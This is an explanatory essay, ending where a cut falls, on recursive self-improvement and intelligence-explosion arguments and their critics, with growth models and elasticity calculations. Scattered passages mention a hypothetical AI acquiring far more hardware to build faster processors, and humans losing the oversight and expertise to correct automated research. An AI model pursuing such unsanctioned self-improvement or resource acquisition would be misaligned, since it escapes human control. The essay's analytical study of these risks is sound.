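# Can AI and cognitive enhancement form a self-improving loop that sidelines human discovery?

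## What is a self-improving loop of intelligence?

In a self-improving loop of intelligence, people or machines help develop technology that makes people or machines more intelligent, and those improved people or machines then do the same again. AI is the usual candidate for such a loop. Drugs, brain implants and genetic methods are also candidates, because they could make the scientists who develop them better at developing the next ones.

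In "Three Major Singularity Schools" (2007), an essay for the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the American AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky distinguished several forecasts about runaway technology that were all loosely called the "singularity". One of them, the intelligence explosion, describes a self-improving loop. Yudkowsky illustrated it with brain-computer interfaces, devices that carry signals between a brain and a computer. If these interfaces made people more intelligent, he thought people would probably use the extra intelligence to design the next generation of interfaces. He argued that because intelligence has always been the source of technology, a technology that significantly improves on human intelligence "closes the loop".

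The essay makes two claims, one much stronger than the other. Yudkowsky's "core claim" is that improved intelligence can be used to improve intelligence further, which closes the loop. His "strong claim" is that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, so progress surges until it meets physical limits. A reader can accept the core claim and doubt the strong one. Someone with an implant might well design a better implant, but it might be only slightly better, or take twenty years to reach patients.

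### From better tools to ultraintelligent machines

The idea has a longer history, which began with people rather than machines. Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, turned it into a research plan in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962). In *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect*, Engelbart (1963) defined augmentation as increasing a person's capability to approach, understand and solve a complex problem. He expected the gain to come from better language, methods and equipment, and from training in their use, so the brain itself did not have to change.

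Engelbart proposed augmenting computer programmers first and gave nine reasons. Most were practical. For example, programmers are easy to test because a program either works or fails. The ninth reason was that augmentation researchers do a lot of programming themselves, so whatever helped programmers would also help the research. He called this loop the plan's "basic regenerative feature".

Engelbart wanted to let groups of four to six people work freely on getting better at whatever programming their own research required. If no gains were obvious after a year or so, they should bring in more formal science. Later, one group would keep improving the researchers' tools, "lifting itself by the bootstraps", while another turned the results into systems for everyone else. Engelbart thought the early work could probably spiral upwards indefinitely, but he gave no rate and did not forecast an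 explosion. His team went on to build the computer mouse and a working hypertext system. These inventions spread around the world, but they never sped up the team's own inventing enough to put it far ahead of the rest of computing.

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers, described a loop in which machines design better machines in his 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could produce successors superior to itself. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make. Many later writers have disputed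 that an explosion would follow.

Good added the condition that the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) quotes the passage without this condition. Good's guess that the first such machine would contain vast artificial neural circuitry has held up much better than his view that someone would more likely than not build one within the twentieth century.

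In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge listed four ways to reach intelligence beyond the human level: computers might become superhumanly intelligent, large networks might "wake up" together with their users, interfaces between people and computers might become very intimate, or biologists might improve the brain. He called the routes that involve people "intelligence amplification" and argued that they deserved as much attention as AI. He thought amplification was very likely easier, because in humans the hardest development problems "have already been solved". His examples ranged from teams of humans and computers at chess tournaments to a direct link into the brain, where even 100 bits per second would help stroke patients. He wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.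 His *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* again listed both amplification and AI as possible paths.

### Loops, automation, acceleration and explosion

The most common name for the process today is recursive self-improvement. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, think the term plausibly originated with Yudkowsky in 2001, and they complain that people use it inconsistently. Ord (2026), for example, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, applies it to everything from cases where humans still do almost all the work to cases where AI does all of it, including cases where the gains soon fizzle out. The AI company Anthropic reserves it for a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and wrote in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that "we are not there yet". The claim that AI is improving itself at a given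 laboratory can therefore be true in Ord's sense but false in Anthropic's.

Ord's wider sense is more useful because it doesn't specify how much of the work people do. But it also leaves open nearly everything people argue about, so it helps to separate four narrower ideas.

A process forms a feedback loop when its output later becomes an input to the same process. Better computer chips power better chip-design tools, which help engineers design better chips. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) mention this example in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* as the kind of loop that past technologies already had. It made engineers more productive without removing them, and a loop need not ever remove them. A loop also need not run away. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Neutrons split uranium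 atoms, which released more neutrons. Each time the team pulled the control rod out a little further, the neutron level rose and then settled at a new plateau. The level kept climbing only after the last pull, when each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 new ones.

Full automation of research means that AI does every step. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish it from automatability, which means that AI could make improvements at least equal to those of human researchers, at equal cost, but companies may still employ the humans because of regulation or slow adoption. No one has fully automated AI research, but small pieces of it already run without a person. For example, Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make the program run as fast as possible. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again.

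That small example also shows why automation need not accelerate progress. How much faster the program gets depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a kernel, a low-level routine that runs on a chip. If it is already 50 per cent efficient, no researcher, human or AI, can more than double its efficiency, so progress would stop there even if an AI took over the job completely. AI research as a whole surely has more room for improvement than one kernel, but new ideas may become harder to find as fast as the automated researchers improve, or the work may have to wait for a scarce input such as computing power.

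Self-sustaining acceleration is growth that keeps speeding up even when outside inputs, such as human researchers and computing power, stay fixed. The growth rate itself has to rise, so a quantity that doubles every year forever does not qualify. Humanity may be the best historical example. Ord recounts that in 1993 the economist Michael Kremer found that the growth rate of the human population had risen roughly in proportion to the population's size over the last million years. In Kremer's model, more people produce more ideas, and better technology supports more people, so the process does not need an outside supply of people or ideas.

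It still did not end in an explosion. In *Doomsday* (1960), von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a curve to two thousand years of population growth and calculated that, if the pattern held, the number of people would go to infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Time magazine's report that year listed the conditions, including unlimited food and no nuclear war. Growth began to slow within about a decade of the forecast, as richer families chose to have fewer children. More technology no longer meant more people, and the weakening of that one link was enough to end an acceleration that had lasted for millennia.

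An intelligence explosion is a rapid, accelerating rise in intelligence driven by recursive self-improvement. Chan and colleagues define it as AI compressing advances that would otherwise take years into months or less. Cunningham and colleagues use a stricter, mathematical definition, in which capabilities go to infinity in finite time. Growth could meet the first definition but not the second, since Ord shows that a quantity can grow faster than any exponential without reaching infinity in finite time.

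No real example exists under either definition. In one of Yudkowsky's hypothetical scenarios from 2013, an AI rewrites its own software or acquires far more hardware, then uses the added intelligence to design molecular factories that build much faster processors. AI researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) were divided on whether anything like this is possible.

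### Three loops

In the AI loop, AI systems help to build better AI systems. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses "self" to mean only that the process refers back to itself, whether or not any single system edits its own code. Usually one model helps to produce a different, later model. The loop can work by improving software or chips, at very different speeds. Chan and colleagues point out that developers can put an improved AI system to work on research almost immediately, while better hardware typically requires years of manufacturing and construction.

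In the human loop, the one in Yudkowsky's bet, people with enhanced minds improve the means of enhancement. Here too, the person who makes the improvement may not be the one who receives it. An adult might get a better implant, but embryo selection would benefit a child, who could not join a laboratory for two decades or more. The improvement must also address whatever is slowing the research. A drug that helped neuroscientists remember more of what they read would do little for the loop if the main delay was waiting for clinical trial results.

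In the joint loop, AI improves human enhancement and enhanced people improve AI. Vinge expected that work on AI would often have applications in amplification, "and vice versa". The loop requires a substantial contribution in both directions. If AI designs excellent brain implants, but the people who have them contribute nothing to AI research that the machines were not already doing, enhancement is only a by-product of the AI loop. Good evidence for the AI loop is therefore weak evidence for the joint one, and almost no evidence about whether enhanced people could keep a loop going by themselves.

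### What it would mean to sideline people

Good wrote that people *need* never make another invention after the ultraintelligent machine, which leaves open whether they would. The word "sidelined" blurs this difference and several others. It can mean that people no longer produce most results, are no longer needed for discovery, no longer choose the questions, or no longer understand the answers.

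Programming at Anthropic shows how people can produce less of the output and still be needed in the process. By May 2026 the company's model, Claude, had written more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's codebase. Staff still chose the goals and reviewed the code, and Anthropic reports that human review had become a new bottleneck. Lines of code are a crude measure of results, as Anthropic acknowledges. The opposite could happen under the automatability that Cunningham and colleagues describe. If AI could match human researchers at the same cost but regulation kept the humans in their posts, people might go on producing most results even though discovery could continue without them.

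People can also choose a question without understanding the answer, or the other way round. Engelbart's 1962 report imagines a demonstration in which a researcher asks a computer to name and define a new concept. The computer then asks the questions and the researcher answers, without having to remember the rules of the analysis. He describes the machine as being in the "executive seat", but he picked the task and can take the finished definition apart and check it. In 2026, an Anthropic employee wrote that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." This person still directs the work but has lost track of it. Conversely, a machine could pick a mathematical problem that no person had thought to pose and solve it in two pages that any graduate student can follow.

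These losses may well make one another worse. Chan and colleagues warn that as people do less of the research, they could lose the expertise they need to find and fix problems in it. Someone who cannot follow the last answer is poorly equipped to choose the next question, and may end up choosing it in name only.

If enhanced scientists drove the loop, humans would still make the discoveries, choose the problems and understand the results, but everyone without the enhancement might lose all of those roles. One of Vinge's informal reviewers pointed out in 1993 that amplifying the intelligence of individuals creates "a rather sinister elite".

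## Does greater intelligence make it easier to create greater intelligence?

Good assumed that each ultraintelligent machine could design a better one. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) set out the argument premise by premise, so that anyone who rejects its conclusion has to say which step fails.

Chalmers distinguished three levels of machine. Human-level AI is at least as intelligent as an average person. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. AI++ is as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument then runs:

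1. There will be human-level AI before long.
2. If there is human-level AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

It follows that there will be AI++ before too long. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Every premise is also qualified by "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, an energy shortage or a decision not to try. Chalmers thought the last was the most likely.

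He gave two arguments for the first premise. One is that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should manage it faster. *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012) gives the evolutionary argument a secondary role because evolution might have needed extraordinary luck to produce intelligence, and there would be no observers on the planets where it failed.

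The second premise depends on how people build the first human-level AI. Chalmers called a method "extendible" if it is easy to improve in ways that yield more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction does not obviously qualify, since getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation does not clearly qualify either, because a more accurate copy of a brain need not be more intelligent than the original. But programmers can nearly always improve a program, and researchers can usually improve a learning algorithm. Chalmers also allowed that enhanced people might find methods of enhancement that nobody can find today. He suspected that biology would limit their speed, so they would be at best the first stage of an intelligence explosion.

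### The step that carries the argument

Chalmers's argument depends mostly on its third premise. He imagined a chain of machines in which each designs the next. The first is more intelligent than its human designers by some amount. If that extra intelligence lets it design a machine more intelligent than itself by at least as much, and the same holds for every later machine, the chain eventually reaches AI++.

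The chain relies on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, the claim that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Suppose each machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than its designer. The 49th machine is then more than a hundred times as intelligent as the people who started the chain. If the gain instead halves each time, to 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent and so on, the machines never become more than about 21 per cent more intelligent than those people, however long the chain runs. Both chains begin with the same 10 per cent gain, so we can't tell which one we are in from a demonstration that one AI can design a slightly better one.

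Chalmers named three ways the thesis could fail: intelligence might have an upper limit, the gains might shrink, or more intelligent systems might not be better designers. He defended the thesis in only a few sentences, comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He suggested that the difference in their design ability was relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing of importance. Two years later, replying to 26 commentaries, he called it "a mild disappointment" that none of them had focused on the thesis, since his whole argument might depend on it.

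The thesis only has to hold for one kind of system that people can build, not for every possible mind, and only for enough generations to reach AI++. Chalmers also showed that the argument works with another ability, such as programming, in place of intelligence. If people can create a better programmer than themselves, and each proportional gain in a system's programming ability brings at least an equal proportional gain in the ability of the programmers it can create, then programming ability will explode. This version helps against critics who deny that intelligence is a single thing, but its defenders must also show that better programming leads to better science or medicine.

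A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences at Berkeley offered a parody of Good's argument. Define a superteacher as someone who surpasses all existing teachers at every kind of teaching. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow, which nobody expects. Chalmers replied that a teacher who is 10 per cent better may not produce pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching, and that pupils' brains have limits. He thought a defender could argue that designing AI is different in both respects. That may be right, but the defender has to show it, because the parody has the same form as Good's argument.

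### Thorstad's pond

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that Turing is a single case from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries remained, and so is weak evidence about what would happen dozens of generations into a chain of self-improving machines. Using Turing as the example also confuses intelligence with design ability, he argues, since many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but much less capable of designing a computer. It is also not obvious that Turing's machines could design anything. These criticisms seem right, and they leave the proportionality thesis without its main example.

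Thorstad also argues that the thesis is probably false over long stretches. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish are caught first and the rest are harder to catch. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s, they approved fewer than one. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but only because research effort grew enough to offset an eighteen-fold fall in research productivity. Thorstad thinks the difficulty comes from the problems that remain rather than from the researchers, so using machines to do the research would not remove it.

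He also argues that a single bottleneck can slow the whole process. For example, if engineers make nine-tenths of an algorithm's work instantaneous but cannot speed up the rest, the algorithm becomes only ten times faster. Physical limits are another obstacle, since the smallest transistors are already only about ten atoms across. Finally, he says that a claim this extraordinary needs extraordinary evidence, so the burden of proof falls on those who expect an explosion.

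The best reply to Thorstad is that he argues only against growth that keeps accelerating until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He concedes that falling research productivity may not be a severe threat to research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". Even that much progress could matter a great deal. Chalmers imagines a system that could achieve in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. Such a system would transform research without any new kind of intelligence. The drug and chip figures also come from research by people whose brains stayed the same. If researchers improved as the problems got harder, the outcome would depend on which changed faster.

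Thorstad's remaining objection is that growth in hardware is a poor measure of growth in intelligence. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites research by Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction.

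These results depend partly on the units, though. Chess and Go ratings use the Elo scale, on which every additional 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by about ten. A steady rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Chalmers had seen that his own argument has the same problem. If it works on one scale of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one, so neither side can settle the question by picking a convenient scale.

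### What human evolution shows

Evolution provides better evidence than Turing does. Yudkowsky notes that human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains and use roughly a fifth of the body's energy, which natural selection trades off against other uses, such as the immune system. As our ancestors' brains became more efficient, they grew, even though smaller brains could have done the same work with less energy. Yudkowsky infers that better "software" in the brain made additional brain tissue more worthwhile. He also sees no sign in the fossil record that progress became much harder. Getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*.

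He supports this with population genetics. A mutation that raises its bearer's fitness by 3 per cent has only about a 6 per cent chance of spreading through the whole population, and in a population of half a million that takes about 875 generations. A mutation with a much smaller benefit will probably never spread. If each improvement to the brain had been worth far less than the one before, the evolution of intelligence should have stalled.

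Yudkowsky acknowledges that competition among our ancestors probably came to depend more and more on brains, which would have sped up the evolution of intelligence and could hide some diminishing returns. If people preferred clever mates, small gains in intelligence may also have brought unusually large gains in offspring. Still, the evidence makes it hard to believe that intelligence ran into steeply diminishing returns between apes and humans.

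The fossil record is weaker evidence for the proportionality thesis. Natural selection did not get better at designing brains as brains improved, so the record suggests how hard each step was for a designer of constant ability, while the thesis is about how much a designer's ability grows with its intelligence. Yudkowsky connects the two by imagining a mind that takes over from natural selection and moves through the same steps faster as it improves. But it moves faster only if its design ability rises with its intelligence, which is the thesis itself.

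### Can a mind improve on itself?

In his essay "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter" (2021), the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang doubts that programs could design better and better versions of themselves without end (Olsen, *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*). His counterexample is a compiler, a program that translates the code people write into instructions that a processor can run.

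Suppose a programmer writes a better compiler and uses the old one to translate it. The new compiler produces fast programs but runs slowly itself, because the old compiler translated it into slow code. The programmer then uses the new compiler to translate its own source code and gets a version that also runs fast. The compiler has improved itself, but repeating the step only yields another copy of that version.

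The compiler example shows that a program can work on itself without starting an endless chain of improvements. It doesn't refute Chalmers, because the compiler translates the same code each time, and that code contains all of its methods for making programs fast. An AI that could write better code for the next compiler could keep improving it after the first round, though it might stop later for the reasons Thorstad gives.

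Chiang also doubts that a genius could make a greater genius. François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras software library, had made a similar point in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". He notes that billions of people have lived and died, and none of them alone has designed an intelligence greater than their own (quoted in Mind Matters, 2018).

That record is weaker evidence than it seems, because none of those people could read the brain's design, edit it or test a changed copy, and an AI might be able to do all three with its own code. Yudkowsky's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (MIRI, 2017) adds that no human could have worked out the strategy of Go alone and then beaten the world's best players, but AlphaGo Zero did so after three days of playing against itself. So we can't infer the limits of a single machine from those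 of a single person. However, AlphaGo Zero did not get better at designing Go programs, so it is not an example of the proportionality thesis.

### Brains, tools and civilisation

Chollet and Chiang both think it is civilisation that improves itself. De Vries quotes Chiang on this in *Until Its Time Comes* and mostly agrees with him. Chollet argues that a brain is one part of a larger system that includes the body, other people, books and computers, so a clever person who grew up alone in the jungle would achieve very little. He accepts that civilisation may eventually build a superhuman AI, but he thinks that AI could not build a better one by itself, any more than one of us could. It would contribute to a loop that has been running for thousands of years and that, he claims, has produced only linear progress.

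Chollet also argued that general intelligence does not exist, citing a theorem that no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied by comparing two methods of predicting the flips of a biased coin. One always predicts heads with a probability of 73 per cent, while the other counts the results so far and adjusts its prediction. On a coin that lands heads 73 per cent of the time, the second method catches up with the first within a couple of hundred flips, and on most other biased coins it does much better. The theorem gives equal weight to worlds without any patterns, but in a world with patterns, some methods are clearly more general than others.

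He replies to the claim about civilisation that chimpanzees also depend on their surroundings, and this did not stop humans from far surpassing them. He imagines AI researchers who think a thousand times faster but use ordinary computers. They would often have to wait for experiments, but he would still expect progress to be perhaps fifty times as fast. The number is a guess, but it makes the disagreement clearer, because Chollet had written that our brains "were never a significant bottleneck" in designing AI. This claim seems too strong. In an interview, AI Podcast Clips' *François Chollet*, Chollet accepted that any problem-solving process can go faster, and argued that speeding up one part turns another part into the bottleneck.

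Yudkowsky was less convincing about growth. He pointed to the world economy, which has grown exponentially, as proof that real systems need not improve linearly. But the economy has also added billions of people and vast amounts of machinery, so its growth is weak evidence about a loop in which only intelligence improves. He broadly agreed with Chollet that science has made roughly linear progress in recent history. He blamed badly run institutions for this, but gave no evidence in the MIRI reply that they were the cause.

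The economist Robin Hanson expects gradual progress for a different reason. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he thinks the key to intelligence is having many tools, none of them fully general. Most of the value of ordinary tools comes from the specialised ones, and living things and industries improve through many small changes. If intelligence is like this, no single insight would let one AI get far ahead of everyone else.

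Hanson rejects the scenario in which a small team with tiny resources finds one big improvement to its AI's architecture and quickly pulls ahead (quoted in Muehlhauser, *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, 2016). In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), he observed that sudden big advances are rare, as are technologies that improve all kinds of abilities and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for long. A technology that combines all three would be rarer still.

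Hanson's case is strong against a lone machine that overtakes the world, but much weaker against an intelligence explosion spread across thousands of companies and millions of AI systems. Hanson has suggested that rising IQ scores and cultural development could lead to very high intelligence anyway. Chalmers answered that three IQ points a decade would add only 90 points in 300 years, which might amount to AI+ but well short of AI++.

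The best reply to Hanson is that improving minds can achieve things that adding more of them cannot. Yudkowsky notes that ten chimpanzees cannot replace one human researcher. He also cites a game in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's best chess player, beat thousands of people who coordinated their moves through an online forum, led by four chess masters. Large groups can clearly waste much of their combined brainpower. But Kasparov had learned from generations of earlier players, so his victory also owed something to the accumulated knowledge that Hanson and Chollet emphasise.

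Yudkowsky himself sets out an argument that supports Hanson. Humans may have outstripped chimpanzees largely because language let each generation build on the knowledge of the last. A species can cross that threshold only once, so a more intelligent successor might gain much less. Yudkowsky replies that humans may have barely crossed it, since they pass on skills slowly and imperfectly, but AIs might copy skills whole and share their thoughts directly.

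### What very able people achieve

Studies of gifted people come closest to a direct test of whether more ability produces more research. The best known, the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, has followed Americans who scored in the top 1 per cent in mathematical reasoning at about age 13. Those near the top of this group later earned more doctorates, published more scientific papers and obtained more patents than those near the bottom. Even among very able people, then, greater ability seems to go with more output.

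This is only a correlation. The highest scorers may also have had better schools, more encouragement or a stronger interest in science. Papers and patents are also poor measures of the ability to design a mind. IQ and similar tests rank people against one another, and their scores have no natural zero, so a person with an IQ of 110 is not 10 per cent more intelligent than one with an IQ of 100 in the sense the proportionality thesis requires.

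The physical differences between people are also small. Yudkowsky gives a correlation of about 0.3 between brain size and IQ, and notes that factors such as childhood nutrition may explain some of it. The mathematician John von Neumann was far more than twice as productive as an average scientist, though his brain was apparently less than twice the average size. Modest differences in the brain can evidently accompany large differences in output, at least at the extreme.

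Extending any of this to machines would be risky. In his reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky explains why people vary so little in their basic mental equipment. Suppose a new mental ability needed ten genes, each carried by half the population. Only about one person in a thousand would have all ten, and sexual reproduction would soon break up the combination. Complex abilities therefore become nearly universal or do not evolve at all, so geniuses have much the same mental machinery as everyone else. The limits of human geniuses therefore do not apply to a machine with a different design. By the same reasoning, the large gains from a little more human ability do not guarantee similar gains above the human range.

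### Which disputes could evidence settle?

Some of these disagreements are about concepts. No experiment will show whether a library is part of its reader's intelligence, or whether the inventor or civilisation deserves the credit for an invention. The choice of scale is also partly a matter of definition. Chalmers's version of the argument, which replaces intelligence with programming ability, avoids the first kind of dispute but still needs a scale.

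Once researchers agree on a scale, they can test the proportionality thesis. They could give several AI systems of different ability the same time, compute and starting code, ask each to build a new AI system, and score the designers and their creations on the same tasks. If the thesis is right, a designer that scores twice as high as another should build a system that scores at least twice as high as the other's. Anthropic tests each new model by having it speed up a program that trains a small AI system. This is a step toward such an experiment, but it measures the program's speed, not the ability of the trained system.

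Variations on the experiment could help resolve the other disputes. To test Hanson's view, researchers could compare one better system with many copies of a worse one. They could speed up the designers without giving them more compute for experiments, and measure how much Chollet's bottlenecks slow them down. They could also let each creation design the next and see whether the gains shrink, as Thorstad expects. His objection would be the hardest to rule out, because gains that held up for five generations could still shrink later.

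## When does a loop accelerate, and when does it die out?

A loop whose gains shrink slightly each time can look almost the same at first as a loop whose gains grow slightly. A short equation shows how far apart they end up:

dA/dt = k·A^r

Here A is a measure of an AI system's ability, dA/dt is the speed at which A rises, and k is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent r determines how strongly this speed depends on A. Doubling A doubles the speed if r is 1, less than doubles it if r is below 1, and more than doubles it if r is above 1.

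Suppose that A starts at 1, k is 1 and time is in years. A then grows as follows:

| Years | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 12.9 |
| 4 | 19 | 55 | 3,125 |
| 5 | 32 | 148 | infinite |

When r is 0.8, each doubling takes about 15 per cent longer than the one before. The loop dies out in the sense that its growth rate falls towards zero, although A keeps rising. When r is 1, every doubling takes about eight months, so growth is exponential. When r is 1.2, each doubling takes about 13 per cent less time than the one before, and infinitely many doublings fit into five years.

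Mathematicians call the point where A becomes infinite a singularity. Ord isn't sure anyone in the field expects this to really happen. He compares it to singularities in physics, which often show where a model must break down because something it leaves out becomes dominant.

After one year, the three loops differ so little that noisy tests of AI ability could easily miss the difference. A loop can be fast without accelerating. If k is 10 instead of 1, the loop with r = 0.8 reaches 59,049 after four years, far above the accelerating loop's 3,125. Ord similarly argues that if AI only made research ten times faster, each year would bring a decade of progress, which could be dangerous even though the progress curve kept its shape.

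### Duplicated effort and harder ideas

To work out what r might be, we need a model of how research produces progress. The American economist Charles I. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, explains one that he first published in 1995. In the notation used here, it is:

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

A is now the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant for their productivity. The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplicated effort. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress if λ is 1, but raises it only about 1.4 times if λ is 0.5, because some researchers repeat each other's work or get in each other's way.

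The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. An idea here means a proportional improvement, such as making a chip 1 per cent denser. If β is zero, the same number of researchers can keep technology growing at the same percentage rate forever. If β is positive, the exponent on A is below 1, so with a fixed number of researchers the growth rate falls towards zero.

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found this effect everywhere they looked, across a range of industries, products and firms. Their best-known case is computer chips, where research productivity fell eighteen-fold, the figure Thorstad cites. From such data, Jones calculates a β of about 0.2 for chips. For the American economy as a whole, he gets about 3, assuming that researchers do not duplicate each other's work.

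With a β of 0.2, each doubling of chip density raises the effort needed for the next by about 15 per cent, which compounds to a factor of eighteen after 21 doublings. With a β of 3, each doubling of productivity multiplies the research needed to maintain the same growth rate by eight.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short commentary on this research, objects to the word "harder". Chip density doubled about 25 times, and going from 32 million to 64 million times the original density is a far bigger step than going from one to two, so there is no reason it should take the same number of people. The objection is fair for chips, because with a β of 0.2, a researcher today adds many more transistors than a researcher in 1971 did, even though the percentage gain is smaller. But it fails for the whole economy, where Jones finds that even improvements of a fixed absolute size have become harder.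 The equation is the same in either case, because β measures the trend whether or not we call it "harder".

Economies have kept growing, even as new ideas have become harder to find, because they kept adding researchers. Jones thinks it unlikely that making researchers better could substitute for adding more. If each year of education makes a researcher 5 per cent more productive, and everyone gets twenty years of it, researchers' productivity rises by a fixed amount. Technology advances faster for a while, but its long-run growth rate does not change. A single pill or implant that made every scientist 20 per cent more productive would be limited in the same way. Growth could continue without more researchers only if researchers kept getting better.

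AI could do this. Suppose that AI does all the research, that the amount of compute (computing power) stays fixed, and that A measures how efficiently AI uses it. Doubling A then lets twice as many AI researchers run on the same chips, so L rises in proportion to A. Putting this into the model multiplies A^λ by A^(1−β), which gives:

r = 1 + λ − β

The loop accelerates if λ is greater than β, that is, if the extra labour from each improvement more than makes up for the next one being harder. With the β for chips and no duplication, r would be 1.8, well into the accelerating range. With a λ of 0.5, it would still be 1.3. But with the β for the whole economy, r would be −1, and A would only triple over the four years in the earlier example. AI research has its own λ and β, so none of these values is a forecast.

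Ord points out that this is a model of a labour explosion, in which the number of AI researchers keeps growing but none is more intelligent than the first. The model may understate what could happen, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent. But it is optimistic in assuming that AI can do every part of the research and that no other shortage slows progress.

### Adding up the loops

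Cunningham and colleagues offer a more general rule, which uses elasticities and does not need fixed exponents. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 per cent and the others stay fixed. In the first equation, r is the elasticity of the speed of progress with respect to A.

In their basic model, A is algorithmic efficiency, or how little compute it takes to train an AI system to a given level. They estimate that the compute needed to match GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, had fallen by a factor of 700 by 2026. Past efficiency gains directly make the next ones easier or harder to find. They also produce more capable AI, which helps find further gains.

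A loop's strength is the product of the elasticities along it. Growth accelerates if the strengths of all the loops add up to more than 1, and fades if they add up to less. Suppose, for illustration, that a 1 per cent gain in efficiency makes AI 0.8 per cent more capable, and that a 1 per cent gain in capability speeds up discovery by 0.5 per cent. The loop through AI capability then has a strength of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. If the direct effect of past discoveries adds 0.5, the total is 0.9 and growth fades. If AI becomes more useful to researchers, so that the 0.5 per cent becomes 0.7, the total rises to 1.06 and growth accelerates, provided that these elasticities hold. Cunningham and colleagues estimate very roughly that the real total is still below 1 but rising.

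Every link in a loop matters because the loop's strength is the product of the strengths of its links. If AI became much more capable but did nothing to speed up discovery, the loop through AI would have a strength of zero. Human population growth stopped accelerating because a link in its loop broke in this way.

It also solves part of the problem of how to measure intelligence. Suppose we replace a capability score with its square. A 1 per cent gain in efficiency then raises the score by twice the percentage it did before, but each 1 per cent rise in the score increases discovery by half as much, so the product of the two effects is unchanged. Researchers can therefore estimate the strength of this loop without first agreeing on which scale is right.

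A total above 1 today can later fall below 1. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", because AI will probably be better at improving some parts of model training than others. Suppose two parts of a training process each use 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Cutting that part to 5 units reduces the compute for the whole process from 100 units to 55. Cutting it tenfold again, to 0.5, reduces it only to 50.5. The part that AI can improve began as half the compute and is now about 1 per cent of it, so the loop that runs through it is now very weak. Progress would stall until AI also learned to improve the other part.

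Revenue creates further loops, because more capable AI earns more money to spend on chips and data, which make AI more capable. This can happen within a single company long before AI has much effect on the whole economy. When several quantities build up together, economists combine all the elasticities in a matrix, because adding the loops no longer works. The system accelerates if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, a single number for how strongly the whole system reinforces itself, exceeds 1.

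In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find that growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic loops together overcome the diminishing returns to ideas. In their simulation, fully automating software research and automating just 5 per cent of other sectors' work led to a mathematical singularity within six years. They call the simulation simple, and a mathematical singularity is not a literal forecast, so the result is better evidence that the loops can reinforce each other than of how soon explosive growth would occur.

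### Loops that move in steps

All these equations assume that ability rises continuously and that each tiny gain immediately helps to produce the next. But a laboratory has to design, train and test a new model before that model can work on its successor. Ord calls the time for one trip around the loop the "generation time", borrowing the term from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear reactions.

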